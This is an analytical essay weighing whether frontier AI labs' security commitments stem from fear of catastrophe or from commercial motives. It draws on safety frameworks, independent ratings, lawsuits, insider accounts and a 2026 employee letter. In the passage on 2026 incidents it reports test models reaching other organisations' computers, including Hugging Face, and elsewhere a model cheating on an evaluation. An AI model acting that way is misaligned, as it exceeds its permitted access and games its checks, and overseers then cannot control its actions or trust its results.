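A company's security targets are binding only if it promises to pause when it misses them. Under its original policy, Anthropic was not supposed to train a dangerous model it could not adequately protect. The companies had made public commitments, which CSET calls tying their hands, and then loosened them when it suited them, so their earlier pledges were weaker evidence of concern than they seemed at the time. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company is free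 to do that.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before it releases a model it rates "High" in a dangerous field such as biology. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to describe the protections it recommended. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reviewed four companies, including these two and Anthropic. It found that all four said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded partly with better security.

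These policies leave a lot to the companies' discretion. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A security team that can be overruled may still be excellent, but its targets are a weaker guide to what the company will do when a launch is at stake.

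### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute published its latest ratings in July 2026. Seven experts examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, including survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert gave grades from A to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks, which include how a company plans to treat the risks it identifies, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

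None of the six areas is specifically about theft, so a good grade does not mean that a company's weights are safe. The institute is also not neutral about AI development. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator in its ratings is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Still, the two most vocal campaigners for lab security were rated higher than the others, though not much higher than Google DeepMind, which campaigned less.

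*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) addresses theft more directly. Among other things, it checks whether a company has set a measurable level of security for each level of danger. In one framework that scored 0% on this criterion, the company promised controls that would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". An outsider could not show that the company had broken this promise, because it contains no number or date.

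The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security as uneven across companies and says it may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers, though it doesn't grade them. Some developers have committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. This is similar to Ladish's guess two years earlier that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Nobody has published a test of how long a lab would hold out against a real attacker, so every rating relies heavily on documents.

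### After the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached computers belonging to other organisations, including Hugging Face. The companies then paused some training, moved staff to security work and delayed releases. The incidents were not thefts, but some defences against theft also apply to them. For example, a limit on outgoing traffic can block unauthorised connections made by a model as well as those made by a spy.

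Although these steps were expensive, they do little to show which explanation is right, because the companies took them after a public embarrassment, when every explanation predicts that they would act. A company that feared catastrophe would want to prevent a worse accident, while one that cared only about its business would want to reassure customers, regulators and investors, especially if, like Anthropic, it was about to sell shares to the public.

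If a company that really feared catastrophe would respond this way 95% of the time, and a purely commercial one 85% of the time, the response multiplies the odds of real fear by only about 1.1. Doing nothing would have cut those odds to a third. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a strong reaction to a scandal is only slight evidence of real fear, whereas a weak reaction would have been much stronger evidence against it.

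The companies' actions after the attention faded are better evidence. OpenAI shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but by December the safety startup Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The new model cheated to get a good score in only 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested. OpenAI may have used the extra time well, but the tracker measures how models behave, not how well a lab guards them. If the extra security staff are still there in two years and the new restrictions still slow down research, the response will look less like public relations.

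Restrictions that a company adopted before it discovered an incident, or before anyone outside knew of it, would be much stronger evidence of its motives than the same restrictions announced a month later. By this measure, Anthropic's work in 2024 and 2025 is better evidence of its motives than anything either company did after the summer of 2026.

### Could one company stop a state?

The companies have a good reply to the complaint that they asked for more security than they built. They can say that they asked the government for help because no private company can protect its models from a determined state on its own.

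Plenty of evidence supports the first part. The International AI Safety Report says that closing the gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that developers lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. Ladish pointed out that a company can hire people to test its systems by attacking them, but they cannot lawfully do everything a spy agency would, such as breaking into a supplier. Employment law also limits how closely a company can vet applicants.

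Even governments often fail to protect their secrets. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone, but China stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into the less secure of the many companies that worked on the project. AI labs also depend on long chains of suppliers.

The second part of the reply is that a lab that paid for SL5 on its own would fall behind its rivals, as both Ladish and Aschenbrenner thought. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 might cost a third of an AI company's budget, and he cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research could take five years. He called the problem a tragedy of the commons, because each lab does better by leaving the expense to others.

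If only one lab pays for stronger security, it may not prevent the catastrophe it fears. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five labs have equally dangerous models, a spy needs only one of them, and each lab has an independent 50% chance of having its model stolen in a given year.

| What the labs do | Chance that a spy gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| Nobody improves security | 97% |
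| One lab cuts its own risk to 5% | 94% |
| All five labs cut their risk to 5% | 23% |

When rivals have equally good models, a company that secures its own models protects its property well but barely reduces the risk to the world, and reduces it even less if spies turn to another lab instead. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a company a weak reason to spend heavily on security when others don't, and a strong reason to campaign for a rule that covers everyone. Concern for trade secrets gives it the opposite priorities, because its own security protects its revenue whatever its rivals do. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe might spend modestly on its own security while lobbying hard for such a rule, even though this looks like hypocrisy.

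The argument is weaker for a company that is well ahead of the others. If only one lab has a dangerous model, that lab's security determines whether a thief can get one. Anthropic withheld Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, from the public, so it could not excuse weak protection for Mythos by pointing to its rivals' weak protection for less capable models.

The difficulty of reaching SL5 doesn't explain why a lab might still be at SL2, or excuse a failure to take cheap precautions. A company can set up an insider-threat programme or require a second person's approval without the National Security Agency's help.

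A lab that cannot protect a dangerous model can also delay training it. The companies would answer that a less careful rival would then train one first, which may be true. But a company that cared only about market share would say the same, so the weakened pause pledges, like the requests for government help, are consistent with both motives.

### Data that could test the reply

Anthropic's figure of 5.2% of staff is one of the few numbers available, and it measures headcount, not spending. It doesn't show how many of those people protected model weights and how many protected customers' data, which any software company has to do. A useful account would separate the two and show whether spending rose before or after a break-in, a government contract or a new rule.

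Knowing which security measures a company rejected would help even more. Suppose its security team had asked for 20 measures and listed the price of each. The reply would be convincing if the executives approved everything that a private company could reasonably do, and refused only a project that would have taken a third of the budget or needed a spy agency's help. It would fail if they turned down cheap measures because these annoyed researchers or might have delayed a launch.

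Spending alone wouldn't show how well a company secured its models, because it can waste money on security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. An auditor could count those exceptions, find out how long each had lasted and ask who had approved it. A company with many controls may be less secure than one with fewer if it allows many exceptions to them.

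Auditors could also hire skilled attackers and record how far they got and whether anyone noticed. The results would need to cover all the leading labs, because the companies' excuse depends partly on what their rivals do. To avoid helping thieves, an auditor could publish only the security level a lab had reached and when.

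## Internal records and the accounts of insiders

Nobody has published an audit that could settle how seriously these companies took theft. Outsiders have only a few internal documents, which came out through lawsuits and leaks, and the accounts of people who worked there. If executives ever discussed using security rules to cripple open-weight rivals, the evidence is most likely to be in their private messages. The best-known records contain no such discussion, but most of them concern money, openness or control of the company, and theft comes up in very few.

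### The emails OpenAI chose to publish

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company in early 2024 for abandoning its original purpose. OpenAI responded by publishing some of the founders' old emails. Fortune (2024) quoted one in which Musk said the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The email helped OpenAI argue that he had also wanted to raise a lot of money.

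Ilya Sutskever wrote the most relevant email in January 2016, a few weeks after the founders announced OpenAI. He was discussing an article about what might happen if AI improved very suddenly. In that case, he wrote, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He favoured sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered the email with "Yup."

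A litigant who chooses which emails to present can make almost any company look thoughtful. Suppose a company's founders hardly cared about safety, but each of the 1,000 emails they exchanged still had a 1 in 200 chance of sounding worried about it. The chance that at least one email sounded worried would be over 99%, so finding one would tell us very little about whether the founders cared.

Sutskever's email is better evidence than this example suggests. He made a specific argument for secrecy eight years before the lawsuit, when OpenAI had no product to protect, and in the same message he admitted a selfish reason for openness. The safety argument therefore came before OpenAI had much commercial reason for secrecy, so the company did not invent it later as an excuse, though it could still have used it as one. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, Sutskever gave competition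 as a more important reason than safety.

In the email, Sutskever was deciding what OpenAI should publish and what it should keep secret. He didn't discuss how to secure the unpublished work against theft.

### The 2026 trial

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The trial record contained hundreds of exhibits and 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The advisory jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had been sincere.

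The most private exhibit was a diary that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept on his computer. The Ringer (2026) quoted a passage asking when he would "be free and truly own my destiny". People can deceive themselves in a diary, but they rarely write one to influence regulators. The passage suggests that Brockman wanted independence, which is compatible with all five explanations.

An exchange from 2017 is more informative. OpenAI's executives told Musk in an email headed "honest thoughts" that they feared he might make himself a dictator, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). He answered that he'd had enough. Musk was then one of OpenAI's main donors, so the executives risked a great deal of money by telling him this. They seem to have been afraid of what one person might do with powerful AI, which is also a reason to keep models away from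 thieves. But they also wanted to run OpenAI themselves, and keeping Musk from controlling it served that purpose.

Axios thought the trial had strengthened the public's fear that money, power and rivalry drive these people more than ideals do. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, noted that Musk and Altman agreed on one thing, that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. Seeking billions is therefore weaker evidence of greed than it looks, since a founder who wanted to save the world would have sought them too.

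The trial was also a poor source of evidence about theft. Musk's lawyer complained that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology or put safety first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk's side treated secrecy as part of the offence, which gave OpenAI a reason to emphasise any safety motive for keeping its technology secret. Neither side needed to show how well the company guarded its model weights to win an argument about a charitable trust.

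Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no smoking gun in two weeks of testimony. One may be even harder to find in future cases, because AI executives have now seen a rival's emails and diary appear in court and will probably be more careful about what they write down. Their messages from before the lawsuit are therefore better evidence than later ones.

### One engineer's memo at Google

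In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document called "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Bloomberg later identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. He argued that while Google and OpenAI were racing each other, volunteers working with open models were catching up at a tiny fraction of the cost. Much of their progress came after the leak of Meta's first Llama model a few months earlier.

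Critics of the big developers like this memo because it seems to show a motive for regulatory capture. Two months before the White House commitments, somebody inside a leading company had warned that free models would take its customers. But Sernau wanted Google to work with the open-source community and publish more, much as it had done with its Android phone software. He also thought secrecy was nearly hopeless, because Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

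The memo was one employee's opinion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that it was real but that he disagreed with its conclusions. The memo shows that Google's leaders could have known about the commercial threat from open models, but not whether they wanted to use security rules to counter it. Sernau was writing about competition and the limits of secrecy, and did not ask for stronger protection against theft.

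### Why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI is the one well-known insider case directly about security. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or algorithmic secrets. He said he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later. By his account, the company's leaders were angry, he received a formal warning, and someone from human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

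OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking. By his account, he had shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He said OpenAI also told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned.

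OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also said that it had dealt with the early 2023 break-in before he joined. But he described an incident that came after his memo, so either there were two incidents or one side has the order wrong.

If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI's leaders treated a warning about spies as disloyalty, and cared more about what their board heard than about Chinese theft. This would be strong evidence that neither fear of catastrophe nor a hawkish view of China was the company's main motive at the time. It would also fit OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI about the break-in.

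OpenAI's version reflects better on the company, because a lab that dismisses people for sharing internal documents is at least enforcing one of the rules that lab security requires. But a planning date is of little use to a terrorist or a foreign spy. Unless the document contained something more dangerous, OpenAI was protecting its commercial confidentiality or its reputation, so the trade-secret explanation best fits even OpenAI's version.

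Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. When Aschenbrenner gave the interview, he had lost his job and was promoting his essays and a new investment firm. OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had punished a whistleblower. Resentment over his dismissal can't explain the memo, though, because he wrote it months earlier, and OpenAI has acknowledged that he raised concerns. The company has released neither document, so outsiders cannot tell how sound his warning was or how much damage the leak did.

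Other insiders may have kept similar stories to themselves. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The people who do speak are therefore an unrepresentative sample, since some are angry enough to take the legal risk and others have their employer's approval.

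### The employees' letter

The petition to "deliberately pace" frontier AI came out on 28 July 2026 as an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories, employees of the leading labs, wanted the US government to support an international effort focused on automated AI research. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text and some rough estimates of how many employees had signed. The other figures in the table come from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories that a GitHub user saved on the first day.

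| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Estimated share of staff who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The staff estimates come from LinkedIn. The share of staff who signed at Google seems to be based on signatures from the whole company but the staff of DeepMind alone, so it is probably too high. According to Willison, the total number of signatures had grown to 1,324 by 2 August.

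Many of the signatories were senior. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) listed Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also signed.

The signatories' request would not burden their employers at first. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that, from what he had heard, those who signed "don't want a pause", only the option of one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their staff weren't defying their bosses by signing it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The number of signatures is therefore only moderate evidence of how worried the staff were.

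Some of the 70 comments that signatories added are much stronger. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophic or existential risks more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". People often convince themselves that their work is good for the world, but they have much less reason to convince themselves that it is harmful and to say so publicly under their own names.

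Some signatories were less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, signed although he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Another 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. They gained no public credit by signing, which suggests they were sincere, but they also risked very little.

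The letter is about the speed of AI development and mentions "security measures" only in passing. It shows that in 2026, three years after the security campaign began, many people in these companies sincerely feared a catastrophe. Some had feared one for much longer, but we can't tell which ones from their signatures.

### People who left

Resigning can require a greater sacrifice than signing a statement. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In the same series of posts, he listed security first among the subjects he thought OpenAI should put much more effort into. His complaint supports Aschenbrenner's, although Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor that benefits when people think OpenAI is careless.

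Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the letter in July and resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so he probably gave up a lot of money, and his sincerity is hard to doubt.

But when worried people leave a company, it loses their influence. If they tend to move from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Leike did, this may help explain why the share of staff who signed the letter was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic also attracts such people anyway, and its chief executive signed, which would have encouraged others to do so.

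### Sincere employees, selective companies

Suppose a lab's researchers sincerely propose 20 policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Five of them would also help the business, so the executives pay lobbyists to promote those five and quietly drop the rest. Every proposal that reaches Washington was written by someone who believes in it, but the company chose which ones to promote for purely commercial reasons.

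Supporting people who already hold convenient views is a familiar way to influence policy. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that industry can support academics "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their mind. A company can do the same with its own staff by promoting those whose fears help sales.

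To find out whether a company did this, we would need to see the proposals it dropped. Aschenbrenner's memo may be one of them. In it he called for expensive work inside OpenAI, and by his account the memo led to a warning, whereas in its public proposals of 2024 and 2025 OpenAI asked the government and chipmakers for help. However, OpenAI also published security measures that would have cost it money, so the pattern doesn't always hold. At Anthropic, some of the most worried people founded the company and still run it, so the executives' choices are less likely to differ from what the staff believe, though the executives still have to answer to investors.

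### What outside experts noticed

Wei and colleagues interviewed observers of AI companies to learn how the companies influence American policy. They conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

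The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the AI race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influencing academics | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company built its model |
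| Social and intellectual status | 7 | Officials who want to be seen with a famous chief executive |
| Influencing the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Most of the experts feared companies would get rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of them the expert doubted this was happening. One said developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because their products weren't yet commercially successful. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first argument is out of date, now that Anthropic earns tens of billions a year. The second is still reasonable for frontier models, but not for the cheap open-weight models that compete with them.

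A former congressional staffer gave an account closer to the regulatory capture explanation. The staffer said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they don't have to spend more but their competitors have to catch up. Some experts also thought that voluntary promises, including the 2023 White House commitments, set the agenda for later regulation. If so, the companies gained influence over future security rules by promising to guard their model weights, whatever their motives.

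Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The study was not designed to establish anyone's motive, and it cannot do so. The experts could see who came to a meeting and what they asked for, but had to guess why. The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or how well it worked. The researchers also showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted them to mention some. The interviews took place before most of the events in the security campaign.

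Studies of documents avoid some of these problems but have the same difficulty with motives. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities and others had sent to US agencies. It found little sign that businesses were swamping officials with technical evidence, since they cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found that the national interest was among the most common justifications. Such a count shows how often people used an argument, but not whether they believed it.

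### Safety concerns and commercial anxiety

Max von Thun, a critic of the companies, thought in 2026 that the fear was real and that money mattered too. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he said that many views about AI safety were "very genuinely held". But he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to cheaper models, and he did not want the government to let them form "a safety cartel". Because his group opposes concentrated corporate power, his concession that they were sincere carries more weight than his suspicion of them.

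Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, said the companies had "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". She thought it suspicious that they were asking to slow down just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices.

The dates support her only partly. The employees published their letter 11 days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Employees worried about either competition or safety would have had a new reason to sign. On 4 June, before either event, Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, as Axios noted, although Chinese models were already taking business from American ones by then.

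Von Thun and Loke were discussing the companies' behaviour in 2026, and their argument is harder to apply to July 2023, when Chinese open-weight models posed little threat to American developers' sales. Sernau's memo shows that some people in the industry were already worried about free competitors, but the competitors he had in mind were mostly building on a model from Meta, which also signed the White House commitments.
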